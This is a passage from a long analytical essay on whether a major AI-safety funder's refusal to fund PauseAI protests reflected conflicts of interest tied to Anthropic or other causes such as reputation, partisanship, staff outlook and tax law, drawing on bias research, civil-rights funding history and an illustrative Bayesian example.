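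The influence of friends is also much harder to remove than a financial stake, which a donor can sell. One commenter concluded that people in these jobs should turn down the shares and have an explicit plan for dealing with the influence of the people they spend the most time with. The commenter thought the warning also applied to pessimists about AI, and it does. Most of the people Elmore works with think that a pause is urgent, and that presumably affects her judgment about who is corrupt. The critics therefore need some sign that the funders' like-minded friends changed a decision before they can dismiss the funders' judgment.

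### What the silence shows

Coefficient Giving could have refused PauseAI for any of these reasons, but nobody there has confirmed that it did. That silence is little evidence of a conflict of interest, because funders without one would also tend to keep quiet. A funder that turns down most of the projects it sees can't publish an explanation for each, and a public explanation could hurt the group it turned down.

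However, Moskovitz has defended other funding decisions. In 2024 he argued with critics on the Effective Altruism Forum about what he would support, and told them that he couldn't control the community's norms but could control whether he fuelled them. Good Ventures was ending its support for several areas that year, so it owed the groups losing money some explanation, which it didn't owe to a group it had never funded. His willingness to argue then makes his silence about protest slightly more noticeable, but he may never have had to decide whether to fund it.

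The silence makes the merits case hard to check. If Open Philanthropy had said in 2023 that a pause was politically impossible, critics could now ask whether it still thought so, and what it would do if it had changed its mind. Instead, they can't tell whether the objection was to the treaty, the tactics, the people or the size of the grant, or even whose objection it was. In the same 2024 exchange, Moskovitz said that Open Philanthropy's staff were not a "homogenous blob of opinions" and that many disagreed with him. Some of them may have wanted to fund PauseAI and expected him to say no.

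## The case that reputation, party politics and outlook matter more

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, is one of Open Philanthropy's harshest critics. He thinks its staff avoided anything that might embarrass Moskovitz, and he doesn't put most of the blame on its ties to AI companies. Other critics blame the staff's own training and opinions. If any of these critics are right, a funder with no connection to Anthropic might also have turned PauseAI down.

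### Embarrassing the donor

In a long 2024 comment, Habryka wrote that Open Philanthropy wanted grantees who wouldn't say anything weird or controversial in public, annoy its allies or strain Moskovitz's relationships. He said nobody told grantees this, because admitting it would also look bad, and they instead got less and less money until they took the hint. He warned that he was speculating about people with reasons to hide their motives and was more likely than usual to be wrong, though he was confident of the broad trend.

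Habryka listed about ten organisations that he thought could no longer get the funder's money for the work they cared about most. One was his own organisation, Lightcone, which had lost its funding for everything except LessWrong, so he had a grievance. He also guessed, with a lot of uncertainty, that Redwood Research would be turned down if it applied. Redwood got its $36 million in November 2025, so either he overestimated the funder's caution or the caution had eased by then.

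He gave a more precise version in *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me* (2025), a podcast episode with Timothy Telleen-Lawton and a co-host. He said Moskovitz became more worried about his reputation around mid-2023 or early 2024. After that, he said, a project had to be obviously safe for Moskovitz's reputation, because staff had too little contact with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions. Open Philanthropy declined to record its own episode but sent a written response.

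Protest groups would nearly always fail that test. A grantmaker might think a lawful march carried little risk, but would have to explain this to Moskovitz, and dropping the idea would be easier. But Elmore got her answer from Open Philanthropy in 2023, possibly before the change Habryka describes.

Moskovitz thought "reputation" was too narrow a word for what worried him. In the online discussion of his 2024 funding cuts, he wrote that controversial grants also caused him stress and used up energy, attention and political influence, which he had less of than money. For example, in 2019 his side had made a grant to a group that later supported Chesa Boudin, San Francisco's controversial district attorney. The grant was for unrelated work and Moskovitz hadn't voted for Boudin, but people in the city blamed him, and a public clarification helped only a little. A donor with that experience has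 good reason to be wary of a protest group, which can't control who turns up or what they do.

Listeners argued about this under *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me*. One collected Moskovitz's objections and thought Habryka's summary lost important nuance, mostly in a way that made Moskovitz look bad. Another replied that Moskovitz seemed to be describing the things a good reputation provides. Either description would lead him to refuse to fund a protest group, even if he didn't care what happened to Anthropic.

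Some of these critics also remember Karnofsky's time in charge as better than what followed. One suggested in 2024 that Open Philanthropy had become more cautious because he had stepped away. Habryka said that it would probably be good for the world if Karnofsky still ran it. These views fit poorly with the conflict-of-interest explanation, since Karnofsky was married to Anthropic's president. If that tie had been holding the funder back, it should have become bolder when he left. But Moskovitz still owned his Anthropic shares for some months afterwards, so a conflict of interest could still have been holding it back.

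### What Good Ventures stopped funding

In June 2024 Good Ventures announced that it would stop funding a few areas, which made up less than 5 percent of its annual giving. It said that working on so many things had stretched its leaders too thin, and they wanted to concentrate on strategies they felt "more bought in" to. It also said that it, not Open Philanthropy's staff, had made the decision, and that the decision did not reflect on the value of the grantees' work. A group could therefore lose its funding even if the staff thought it was doing well.

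The announcement did not list the areas. Todd's *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety* lists those in AI safety, using his own categories. They include many Republican-leaning think tanks, research on whether AI systems can have morally important experiences, outreach to high-school students, and the rationality community, a movement centred on LessWrong that tries to improve human reasoning. Todd estimated that many of the affected organisations could reach only about a quarter of the field's philanthropic money. He had advised on a recent Survival and Flourishing Fund round, and thought these organisations had to be 1.5 to 3 times as good as other applicants to get a grant in it.

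Some of the cuts had nothing to do with AI. Rethink Priorities, where Elmore used to work, lost support for research on farmed invertebrates and wild animals, according to *Has your organisation lost funding*. Anthropic gains nothing from a cut to this research, so a conflict of interest doesn't predict it, but a donor tired of defending unusual causes might well make it. Moskovitz wrote that he and his colleagues had looked for areas where they had little conviction and the potential for pain was high. He did not say whether he had judged protest this way, but if he doubted that protest worked, it would have been an obvious candidate.

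The announcement also made it harder for new applicants to get funding. Good Ventures said it would not expand into new causes in the near term by default. Berger (2024), in *An update from Good Ventures*, added that Open Philanthropy would have a higher bar for grants that drew on the foundation's limited attention. PauseAI would not have been a new cause, since Good Ventures already funded AI safety, but a first grant to a protest group would have required a lot of attention for very little money.

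In October 2025 Good Ventures partly reversed course, becoming open again to funding work on the moral status of AI and to considering, case by case, a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy work and some research on humanity's long-term future. Open Philanthropy did not consider this a huge change, because it was working more and more with other donors. Neither Todd's list nor the October update mentioned protest. If fear of embarrassment was the main obstacle, peaceful protest should also become easier to fund as that fear eases, but there is no reason to expect greater tolerance for odd research to help PauseAI if the obstacle was a conflict of interest involving Anthropic.

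### Party politics

Habryka inferred from various conversations that Open Philanthropy would not fund policy work that was "even slightly right of center". He said he doubted that conflicts of interest were the reason. He thought Moskovitz, one of the biggest donors to the Democratic Party, didn't want to be associated with the right. By Habryka's figures, Moskovitz gave $24 million to support Joe Biden in 2020. Habryka feared that AI policy groups would avoid working with Republicans because they might lose all their funding.

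Muehlhauser, posting as lukeprog, confirmed that Good Ventures had such a limit but called it fuzzy and much narrower than Habryka claimed. He wrote that Good Ventures paid for plenty of work involving Republicans, including the Horizon fellowships in Congress. He said his team had also spent years looking for right-of-centre projects to recommend to other donors. Millions of dollars, and maybe tens of millions, were available, but few projects looked good enough. Habryka did not believe that a lack of good projects was the problem. He thought the funder's earlier choices had kept Muehlhauser from meeting most of the people who could run them.

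The two sides also disagreed about what counted as right of centre. In *Has your organisation lost funding*, someone asked for examples of right-of-centre groups that Open Philanthropy had supported. One answer was Civita, a Norwegian think tank that builds conservative support for foreign aid. The reply was that the complaint was about American politics, and that Norway's right of centre is very different.

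An AI safety researcher thought that if avoiding some grants gave Open Philanthropy more influence over American elections, that influence might well be worth more than the grants. Habryka answered that avoiding them would have very little effect on who won, and that hiding the restriction misled everyone who depended on the funder.

Loyalty to the Democrats would lead a donor to refuse conservative groups whatever they thought of Anthropic. It does much less to explain a refusal to fund PauseAI, which belongs to neither party. One participant in the 2024 discussion imagined a new left-leaning funder for projects that Open Philanthropy wouldn't fund, and suggested that it support activism like PauseAI's. If Moskovitz also saw PauseAI as left-wing, his party loyalty should have made a grant more likely.

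Fear of Republicans in power is a more plausible reason to avoid protest. Moskovitz said in 2024 that he was anxious about retribution for his work in national politics. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reports that the Trump administration has since looked for ways to punish nonprofits that it believes support unlawful protest and political violence, including building racketeering cases against foundations even when a grant seems to have no direct link to an act of civil disobedience. A bill by Senator Ted Cruz would allow criminal charges against organisations that fund or coordinate protests that turn violent. A major Democratic donor who paid for pickets would be an easy target. But Trump was out of office in 2023, so this fear explains recent caution better than it explains the answer Elmore got.

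### The staff's outlook

In the 2024 discussion, someone who worked on AI policy replied to Habryka that the political manoeuvring worried them less than how Open Philanthropy's staff thought. This person said the staff had tried to block or restrain several efforts to explain the dangers of AI plainly to policymakers, usually because the staff considered the people involved too inexperienced.

The critic accepted that there was a trade-off. Many people who understood the technical arguments had never worked in politics, and many experienced policy people had only just started to think about AI. Some of the funder's gatekeeping might have prevented harm. But the critic thought the staff had usually handled this trade-off badly, although they had become less obstructive over time.

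The critic also described a culture in which people checked with one another before acting and criticised action much more readily than inaction. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement, signed by many leading AI researchers, that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. The critic suspected that the statement would never have appeared if Hendrycks had been closer to Open Philanthropy, because he would have had to defend his plan in a document of at least ten pages.

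A funder who worries about inexperienced messengers would worry about them in polite meetings as much as at marches, whether they were criticizing OpenAI or Anthropic. Such a funder would rate PauseAI US poorly even if it never held another protest, because it sends volunteers to meet lawmakers.

Jason Green-Lowe links this caution to the staff's careers. In *An Activist View of AI Governance*, a 2025 series of posts, he argues that funders support too much research and too little advocacy partly because most of their staff are researchers. He ran the Center for AI Policy, the lobbying group that appealed for money to avoid closing, which Open Philanthropy had decided not to fund.

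To test this, he used LinkedIn and employers' websites to look up the grantmaking staff of five funders: Open Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Longview, the Long-Term Future Fund and the smaller Macroscopic Ventures. He counted people as political experts if they had worked full-time in politics or government for several years after college and had some experience of trying to persuade people of a political position. Research at a Washington think tank did not count.

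Only one person clearly qualified as a political expert. Five more were close calls, and Green-Lowe counted each of them as half an expert. Another ten had roughly a year of political experience and counted as 0.15 each, for a total of 1 + 2.5 + 1.5 = 5 experts. He also found 15 people with mainly research backgrounds, and he counted each of the five close calls and three of the group of ten as half a researcher. That made 15 + 2.5 + 1.5 = 19 researchers, or almost four for every political expert.

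The weights are arbitrary but don't make much difference. Counting all five close calls as full political experts, and none as researchers, would still leave 16.5 researchers to 7.5 experts, a bit more than two to one. Other choices matter more. Green-Lowe counted recent graduates as researchers, included posts that Longview had not yet filled, and left out the Survival and Flourishing Fund's anonymous advisers. He also couldn't see how much say each person had. Most of the funders sometimes consult outside political experts, though he thought many of these were too junior and that staff could ignore them.

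He sent his draft to all five funders a week before publishing it. Several corrected factual errors, but he says none answered his main point. By then Open Philanthropy had hired a governance expert, shortly after deciding not to fund his group.

The count shows that few grantmakers had worked in politics, but not that this changed their decisions. Green-Lowe estimated that the American AI governance field had about three researchers for every advocate, so funders who hired from it without any preference would end up with a similar ratio. A sincere belief that the field still needed more research could also explain both the grants and the hiring.

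It is also unclear whether the experts Green-Lowe wanted could judge a protest group. Someone who spent ten years in Congress might know how to get a bill through committee but not how to expand a group from 30 volunteers to 3,000. Professional lobbyists may like protest even less than researchers do, because their work depends on good relations with the people protesters annoy. A funder assessing PauseAI would need someone who had organised a grassroots campaign, and Green-Lowe did not count such people separately.

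If his explanation is right, we would expect research-minded funders to neglect most kinds of advocacy, including advocacy that would help Anthropic. A funder protecting the company should be willing to pay for advocacy that helps it. Hiring experienced organisers should also change research-minded funders' decisions, but would have little effect on a funder determined to protect Anthropic.

### What the law allows

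American law gives private foundations some reason to be careful. Good Ventures Foundation is one, with assets of $7.94 billion in 2024 according to ProPublica's *Good Ventures Foundation*. The IRS's *Private foundation taxable expenditures* says that such foundations owe tax on money they spend trying to influence legislation. According to an IRS manual, any amount counts, and a foundation that breaks the spending rules repeatedly or flagrantly can lose its status. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Propaganda influencing legislation* (2012) covers both direct lobbying and grassroots lobbying, which means urging the public to press lawmakers.

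These rules restrict lobbying, and most protest is not lobbying. The IRS's *Taxable expenditures* exempts discussion of broad social and economic problems unless it addresses the merits of a specific legislative proposal. Picketers who ask Anthropic to stop building more powerful models are addressing a company, but a march for or against a particular bill would be riskier for a foundation to fund.

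PauseAI US also meets lawmakers, and some of those meetings probably count as lobbying. Alliance for Justice's *How Can Foundations Support Policy Change* explains that a foundation can still support a charity that lobbies if the grant is for general purposes and not earmarked for lobbying. PauseAI US has the right legal status for such a grant.

The law gives a foundation little reason to refuse to fund a peaceful march, but illegal protest is different. Adler & Colvin's *Nonprofits and ICE* (2025), a guide from a law firm that advises nonprofits, states that private foundations can fund lawful protest and publicly embrace it, but that a charity can lose its tax exemption by supporting illegal activities. Teaching material from UT Law CLE describes a 1975 ruling in which the IRS refused to treat a group as a charity because it mainly sponsored demonstrations and had urged people to block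 vehicles and pedestrians and disrupt the work of government. Stop AI, whose members have blocked OpenAI's doors, would be a risky grantee for the same reason.

A 2026 appeal to donors, *if you want us to win; choose advocacy instead*, attributes part of advocacy's shortage of money to legal form. Most private foundations avoid social welfare organisations, which can lobby without limit but require more paperwork from foundations that fund them. Dickens, the private donor, replied that advocacy charities such as PauseAI US are also short of money, although foundations can fund them easily, so legal form was not obviously an important cause. Coefficient Giving can legally fund both charities and social welfare organisations, and the appeal attributes its caution to reputation.

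Foundations outside AI may be just as reluctant to fund protest. *My Grandfather Showed Me Why Protest Is Essential*, an opinion piece in the Chronicle of Philanthropy, criticizes progressive philanthropy for often avoiding confrontation and direct action, and funders for confusing risk with illegality. One writer's impression doesn't establish how common this is. But if most foundations with no stake in AI also avoid protest, Coefficient Giving's refusal to fund it is not unusual, and critics need better evidence that Anthropic had anything to do with it.

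### Where trust in Anthropic comes from

Habryka did think ties to AI companies mattered a little. In November 2023 OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman, who returned as chief executive within days. Habryka believed the crisis had destroyed Open Philanthropy's relationship with the company, so grantees could now criticise OpenAI freely. He thought criticising Anthropic was still "slightly risky". A grantee could mix praise with criticism, but telling Anthropic it was harmful or should stop would count as bad judgment. He thought Open Philanthropy had been much worse about this in the past, and that its concern for reputation now did more damage elsewhere.

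PauseAI tells Anthropic to stop, so even on Habryka's account its message was the kind that could cost a grantee money. The risk was probably greater in 2023, when Elmore approached the funder. Fear of bad press doesn't explain why Anthropic would need gentler treatment than OpenAI, since a picket outside either office could embarrass Moskovitz. If Habryka is right about the difference, Open Philanthropy also cared what people at Anthropic thought of it. That concern is hard to separate from the personal ties and the wish for access.

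The policy critic found a similar bias in the staff's outlook. Open Philanthropy's leaders had steered many people towards testing AI models and helping companies write their own scaling policies, which the critic attributed largely to trusting the companies too much. The critic imagined the staff thinking that Anthropic might figure out how to make AI safe. Staff who believed that would have a sincere reason not to pay for a campaign to stop Anthropic.

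But people often come to trust a company because they know and like its staff. Dario Amodei was advising Open Philanthropy and sharing a house with Karnofsky several years before he founded Anthropic. Open Philanthropy acknowledged in 2016 that it was sometimes "difficult to disentangle the case for a grant from the relationships around it". The same is true of the case against a grant. A grantmaker may have come to trust Anthropic through friendships there, and thought PauseAI misguided because of that trust. If so, outlook and personal ties are parts of the same explanation.

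Some people befriended Anthropic's founders because they already shared the founders' views. Other grantmakers may have started out undecided and come to trust the company through their friends. Both groups would give the same reasons for refusing to fund protests.

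## How to tell a conflicted decision from an honest one

Two grantmakers may turn PauseAI down in the same words, even if one would have refused anyway and the other refused only because of friends at Anthropic. The second decision is biased because it would have been different without the tie. This is hard to find out in a real case, since nobody can observe, for example, which grants would have been made in 2023 if Moskovitz's money had been in government bonds. Psychologists study the effect by giving people a stake at random and measuring how it changes their judgment. Medical researchers usually can't do that, so they compare large numbers of studies by people with and without a stake. Both kinds of research suggest that asking decision-makers whether a stake influenced them reveals little.

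### Why sincerity doesn't settle it

Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, review experiments that they and their colleagues based on a real Texas lawsuit in which an injured motorcyclist sued a car driver for $100,000. They randomly assigned students to play the motorcyclist or the driver. Both sides read the same 27 pages of evidence and guessed what a real judge had awarded after reading it. Students earned a bonus for a close guess, and the other side never saw their guesses, so they had good reason to be accurate. Each pair then had half an hour to agree on a settlement, and their legal costs rose the longer they took.

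Some students knew which side they were on before they read the evidence. In those pairs, the motorcyclist's guess was on average $18,555 higher than the driver's, and 28 percent of pairs failed to settle. When students learned their side only after reading, the average gap was $6,936, and 6 percent of pairs failed to settle. All the students had a stake by the time they guessed, but it had much more effect on those who had it while reading. They had weighed the evidence differently. They weren't lying to get a better deal, since a wrong guess cost them the bonus.

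Babcock and Loewenstein describe an older, simpler experiment in which one person works seven hours for $25 and another works ten. People cast as the seven-hour worker thought the other should get $30.29 on average, while people cast as the ten-hour worker thought they should get $35.24. Either side could defend its answer, since the ten-hour worker would get $35.71 under equal hourly pay and $25 under equal total pay. People can lean towards whichever principle suits them without believing anything unreasonable.

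The evidence on small protests is thin, so a grantmaker has the same freedom and can reasonably stress either the risk of a backlash or the neglect of public pressure. Open Philanthropy's leaders had known Anthropic's founders for years before Elmore asked about a pause, so they were like the students who knew their side before reading. But Elmore had also chosen her side before she judged the funder's reasons, and her organisation needed money. The experiments give no reason to trust her sincerity more than theirs. The participants were also students playing for a few dollars, so the results don't show how far a large shareholding or a marriage would shift an experienced grantmaker's judgment.

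Some people might take openness about a conflict, such as Karnofsky's frankness about his wife's shares, as a sign that it did no damage. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) describes an experiment on the effects of disclosure. People guessed the value of jars of coins that they could see only briefly and from a distance, after getting suggestions from advisers who had studied the jars up close. Some advisers earned more if the guess was accurate, and others if it was high. In some of the pairs with a conflict of interest, the experimenters told the guesser how the adviser was paid.

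The jars held about $18 on average. Advisers paid for accuracy suggested about $16.50, those with a hidden conflict about $20, and those with a disclosed conflict about $24. The people guessing discounted the advice when they knew about the conflict, but too little to offset the extra exaggeration, so disclosure left them worse off.

*When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) studied two reasons for this. Advisers may exaggerate to make up for how much they expect people to discount their advice, or they may feel that having given a warning releases them from the duty to be careful. These results matter well beyond experiments with coin jars because virtually every conflict-of-interest policy relies on disclosure, as *The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah) points out.

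Disclosure has worked better in other experiments, particularly those that included features such as feedback, sanctions and norms. Cain and Banker (2020) reply in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* that disclosure works best in laboratories where it is unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying on purpose. They think it remains risky in fields such as medicine, where bias is often unintentional. Reputation might also restrain advisers who expect to need their clients again. Deck and Tracy tested such advisers in a coin-jar experiment in *Keeping a Clean Reputation* and still concluded that compulsory disclosure can make matters worse, though it may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients. Karnofsky deserves credit for his frankness, but we can infer very little from it about whether the tie affected Open Philanthropy's decisions.

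### Drug trials

Medical researchers have the best evidence on how to detect bias that nobody admits. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017) reviewed 75 papers comparing drug and medical device studies paid for by the manufacturers with studies paid for by others. The manufacturers' studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked (95 percent confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. The reviewers rated the evidence as moderate in quality for the first figure and low for the second.

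The industry studies did at least as well as the others on the usual checks. The reviewers found no difference in how well the two groups randomised patients or in whether they reported results selectively. Industry studies did better at blinding, which means keeping people in a trial from knowing who is getting the real treatment. But their conclusions matched their own results less often, at 0.83 times the rate of the other studies. The reviewers concluded that the industry studies had a bias that the standard checks could not explain. Lisa Bero, one of the reviewers, said in the University of Sydney's *Industry funding biases drug study findings* (2017) that researchers had no validated way to detect such "subtle but systematic biases".

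Suppose that 50 out of 100 independent studies favour a drug. At 1.27 times that rate, about 64 out of 100 industry studies would favour it. If sponsorship caused the whole difference, it changed the result of about 14 studies, and the other 50 would have been favourable anyway. Someone who read all 64 might find nothing wrong with any of them and not know which 14 to distrust, because the bias appears only when the industry studies are compared with the independent ones.

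The same could be true of grants. Coefficient Giving might have a careful memo behind every refusal and still lean towards Anthropic overall. But medical reviewers can compare thousands of trials, while AI safety has only a handful of large funders and a few protest groups. Even in medicine, a sceptic can ask whether manufacturers simply pay to test the drugs they already expect to work, and such alternative explanations are much harder to rule out with so few grants.

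### Foundations with no stake in the target

A comparison also needs a baseline for how often foundations fund protest when they own nothing that the protesters threaten. If they rarely do, a refusal by a funder with Anthropic shares is unremarkable. The American civil rights movement is the best source for this baseline, because historians and sociologists have studied who paid for it.

The sociologist Herbert Haines compared the outside income of seven civil rights organisations from 1952 to 1970. They ranged from the moderate National Urban League to the Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee (SNCC), which he ranked as the most radical. Outside income included government money and gifts from individuals, churches, unions, foundations and companies. Morgan (1990) summarises the findings in *An Imperfect Assessment of Movement Flank Actions*. The moderates' outside income generally rose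 from 1957, and the movement's total rose sharply in the 1960s. After 1965 the income of the two most radical groups, SNCC and the Congress of Racial Equality (CORE), generally fell. Haines concluded that the radicals had helped increase the moderates' income.

Morgan's main complaint is that 46 percent of the income figures are estimates or missing. The timing also leaves other explanations open, since donors in the 1960s were reacting to new laws, riots and the news as well as to the radicals. Still, as in AI safety, money for the cause grew quickly and went mostly to people who didn't frighten the donors.

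In *Channeling Black Insurgency* (1986), Craig Jenkins and Craig Eckert studied the movement's wealthy backers. They found that foundations mostly reacted to protest already under way and gave mainly to moderate groups with professional staff, a pattern they called channelling. A foundation can turn a movement towards lawyers and offices by paying for them, without meaning to weaken the protests.

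The Ford Foundation, for example, then the largest in the world, increased grants relating to African Americans from 2.5 percent of its domestic programme spending in 1965 to 40 percent in 1970, according to Rockefeller Archive Center's *Big Philanthropy and Social Justice*. By 1970 the Urban League was receiving just over $4 million a year, while the five other civil rights groups in the comparison each received well under $500,000. Christopher Edley, the foundation's first Black programme officer, had pushed it to do more. But after visiting SNCC, CORE and Martin Luther King's organisation, he reported in 1965 that none of them could give the movement capable leadership.

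Edley's report reads as a judgment on the merits by someone who wanted the movement to succeed. But his president was known to be conservative about race, and Edley may have written what he thought the president would accept. Fifty years later, an outsider who can read the report still can't tell which it was. The president also had some reason to be cautious. When the Ford Foundation did start giving money, white supremacists called for a boycott of Ford cars, although the foundation was independent of the carmaker. In 1967 it gave $475,000 to CORE's Cleveland chapter, partly to register voters, and its next president eventually had to appear before Congress because of the outcry.

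Other funders were just as wary. HistPhil's *Movement Capture and the Long Arc of the Black Freedom Struggle* (2020) describes public and private funders who scaled back their support for grassroots action once communities demanded resources and power. According to The Forge, a publication for organisers, the Ford and Field foundations reached funding agreements with Cesar Chavez, the farmworkers' leader, that ruled out pressure on the "economic sphere", meaning the big farm businesses.

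Most of these funders held no shares in the protesters' targets, which were typically segregated schools, local officials and lunch counters. So funders are often cautious about protest even without a stake like the one Moskovitz had in Anthropic. *Black Liberation and the Foundations of Social Control* argues that foundations promoted gradual reform to protect the corporate wealth that dominated their boards. That may be true, but nearly every big donor has a stake in the wider economy, so that stake can't explain why one pays for protest and another refuses. Some foundations did pay, and NCRP's *Freedom Funders and the Civil Rights Movement* (2023) praises the courage of those that supported the movement between 1955 and 1965, when reform still looked very unlikely.

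### The Garland Fund

The Garland Fund is the funder whose motives we can examine most closely, because its letters and minutes survive. Charles Garland, a young radical who at first refused a $1 million inheritance, put the money into a fund for left-wing causes in 1922. One of its first grants went to the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP) for a campaign against lynching, then the organisation's main concern. By 1954 the NAACP was best known for its lawsuits against segregated schools.

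In *The Price of Civil Rights*, Francis (2019) argues that the fund caused this change. She calls it movement capture, where funders use their money to reshape the agenda of an organisation that needs it. Francis read the minutes of the NAACP's board meetings from 1911 to 1940, about eleven a year, and coded the issues they mentioned. Racial violence ranked first every year up to 1931, and then education did. The fund had stopped accepting applications in 1929 and begun to design its own projects. In 1930 its directors voted 6 to 5 for a $100,000 plan of lawsuits in which education was prominent and lynching had almost disappeared.

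The letters give her account some support. Walter White of the NAACP was slow to send the fund a proposal. When he did, he told the director who had asked for it that he had drafted it along the lines suggested and had "no pride of authorship". The NAACP was in a weak position because no donor had given it as much as $1,000 before the fund came along. Wealthy people thought it too radical, while the less confrontational Urban League already had money from five foundations.

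John Fabian Witt, a legal historian, sees the same relationship differently. He contends that the NAACP's leaders also steered the fund's money towards plans they already had, in an exchange summarised by Ernst (2020) in *Francis and Witt on the NAACP and the Garland Fund*. Witt (2022), in *Garland's Million; or, the Tragedy and Triumph of Legal History*, adds that the fund was willing to support confrontation. Its first award went to striking miners, and the school lawsuits took only about 3 percent of its total spending. The fund's money nearly doubled in the stock market in the 1920s while it was paying for strikes, so a general stake in American business didn't make it timid. Witt (2025), in *Ten Arguments in The Radical Fund (Part I)*, maintains that the lawsuits were also meant to help Black workers organise, by getting them education and legal protection from violence.

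The fund had a different kind of conflict of interest, because James Weldon Johnson led the NAACP while sitting on the fund's board. *Lessons for Nonprofits in The Radical Fund* (Balkinization, 2025), part of a symposium on Witt's book, draws a lesson about self-dealing from the fund. Johnson's tie to a group that wanted money would push a funder toward giving to that group, whereas Moskovitz's tie to a company that protesters wanted to stop would push a funder away from paying for the protests.

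Francis and Witt have boxes of private letters and still disagree about who captured whom. Critics of Coefficient Giving have less evidence, only a few public statements and Elmore's memory of a conversation. Even a leaked memo might not settle the argument, so it makes more sense to ask how much each known fact should change our opinion.

### A worked example

Bayes' rule is the standard way to tell a conflicted decision from an honest one. An evaluator starts with the odds that the funder is biased. For each new fact, the evaluator estimates how likely it would be if the funder were biased and how likely if the funder had judged honestly, then divides the first figure by the second and multiplies the odds by the result.

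The numbers below are all invented. They start from even odds, as if we had no idea whether the funder was biased.

| Fact about the funder | Chance if biased | Chance if honest | Odds multiply by | Chance of bias afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It refuses to pay for protest against AI companies | 90% | 80% | 1.125 | 53% |
| It pays for confrontation elsewhere but not here | 60% | 30% | 2 | 69% |
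| It publicly calls for the companies to slow down | 20% | 50% | 0.4 | 47% |

The refusal barely changes the odds of bias, because an honest funder would usually refuse too. The estimated chance of that is as high as 80 percent because of the history of foundations. Paying for confrontation elsewhere is twice as likely from a biased funder, so it raises the odds much more, to 1.125 × 2 = 2.25 to 1, or 69 percent. The public call is only 0.4 times as likely from a biased funder, so it lowers the odds to 2.25 × 0.4 = 0.9 to 1, or 47 percent.

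After all three facts, our estimate is almost back where it started. Someone who initially thought bias was 80 percent likely would also change little, ending at 78 percent, and someone who started at 20 percent would end at 18. Both could reason correctly from the same evidence and still disagree, which is roughly what Elmore and the funder's defenders do.

We can multiply the odds like this only if learning one of the facts wouldn't change how likely we think the others are, whether we assume the funder is biased or honest. Otherwise we count some of the evidence twice. We could easily do this with the second row, because "but not here" repeats the refusal in the first row. So the 60 and 30 percent have to be the chances of paying for confrontation elsewhere among funders that have already refused to pay for it here.

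The public call may not be independent either. A biased donor who faces criticism for refusing the protesters has a motive to sound like them. If that raises the chance of a public call from a biased donor to 40 percent, the call multiplies the odds of bias by 0.8 instead of 0.4, and the final odds are 1.8 to 1. This one plausible change raises the chance of bias from 47 to 64 percent.

These percentages are part of an example and don't estimate the chance that Coefficient Giving is biased. The example is useful because people working through it have to say how likely each fact would be if they were wrong. Critics have accused the same funder of withholding money from protest to protect Anthropic and of funding alarm about AI to enrich it. But if a biased funder is more likely than an honest one to refuse a group, it must be less likely to fund that group, so refusing and funding it can't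 both be evidence of bias. Defenders can make the same mistake if they treat every refusal as good judgment and every grant to a critic of the companies as proof of independence.

### Four comparisons

The most useful facts are those that would be much more likely under one explanation than the other. Four comparisons could produce them.

The obvious first step is to compare funders who have shares or relatives at AI companies with funders who don't. If the first group refuses to pay for protest and the second agrees, the ties look more important. But nobody assigned the ties at random, as the experimenters did with the sides in the Texas lawsuit, and the people who chose to invest in Anthropic might have disliked PauseAI anyway. A fair comparison needs funders that held similar views about AI before any of them had a tie. It should also allow for size, since a small fund has less of a reputation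 to lose than a billionaire.

One test is to compare how the same funder treats protest in AI safety and in a cause such as animal welfare, where it has no stake in the companies that campaigners criticise. If it pays for confrontational campaigns there, a general dislike of protest can't explain its refusal to pay for them in AI safety. Fear of embarrassment is also a less convincing explanation, because an animal rights picket can embarrass a donor too. The refusal could still be honest, since the campaigns in the other cause might have a better record or a more winnable demand, or different staff might choose the grants. The comparison is most informative when the tactics are alike and the evidence for them is about equally good.

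A third comparison is between target companies. A funder that is loyal to Anthropic should be more willing to pay for a picket outside OpenAI or Meta than outside Anthropic. A funder that thinks pickets don't work, or that wants to keep its access to every company, should refuse to fund any of them. This comparison is hard to make with grants to PauseAI or PauseAI US, because both groups protest against several companies and want a treaty that would bind them all, so a grant to either would threaten Anthropic as well as its rivals. Grants for criticism of a single company are a possible substitute, but a funder can be comfortable paying for a critical report and still be nervous about paying for a protest.

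The last comparison is between the funder's decisions before and after a tie changes. Muehlhauser left Anthropic's board in 2024, and Moskovitz and Tuna moved their shares to a nonprofit in early 2025. If the board seat or their personal ownership of the shares was holding the funder back, the funder should have become more willing to pay for protest afterwards. However, friendships can outlast a board seat, and much else changed in those years, including the technology, public opinion and Good Ventures' tolerance for controversy.

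Comparison with a funder without ties can help to separate these influences. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a funder approves 2 of 20 protest applications before selling its shares and 6 of 20 afterwards. If a funder that never owned shares went from 4 approvals to 8 over the same period, both approved four more, and something other than the sale probably explains the rise. If the other funder had stayed at 4, the sale would be a much better explanation. Because only a few protest groups ask for money, real figures will be smaller, and a single grant could reverse the result.

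Comparisons can also be self-serving. Babcock and Loewenstein describe a study of pay negotiations in Pennsylvania in which teachers' unions and school boards each listed the districts they considered comparable to their own. Average pay was about 2.4 percent higher in the districts the unions listed than in those the boards listed. Some negotiators may have chosen their lists tactically, but others probably believed the districts were comparable. Critics and defenders of Coefficient Giving could likewise choose grant comparisons that favor their side, so they should decide which funders, causes and years to compare before they look at the results.

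## What the grant record shows

Jaan Tallinn bought shares in Anthropic in 2021, and two years later he paid for campaigns to stop companies like it. For the second half of 2023, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) lists $88,900 of his money for Elmore's "AI Moratorium Movement", the campaign that grew into PauseAI US. It also lists $20,000 for PauseAI and $30,000 for "Colbourn AGI Moratorium", which brings the total to $138,900. Coefficient Giving, whose main donors also owned shares in Anthropic, is not known to have funded any protest group.

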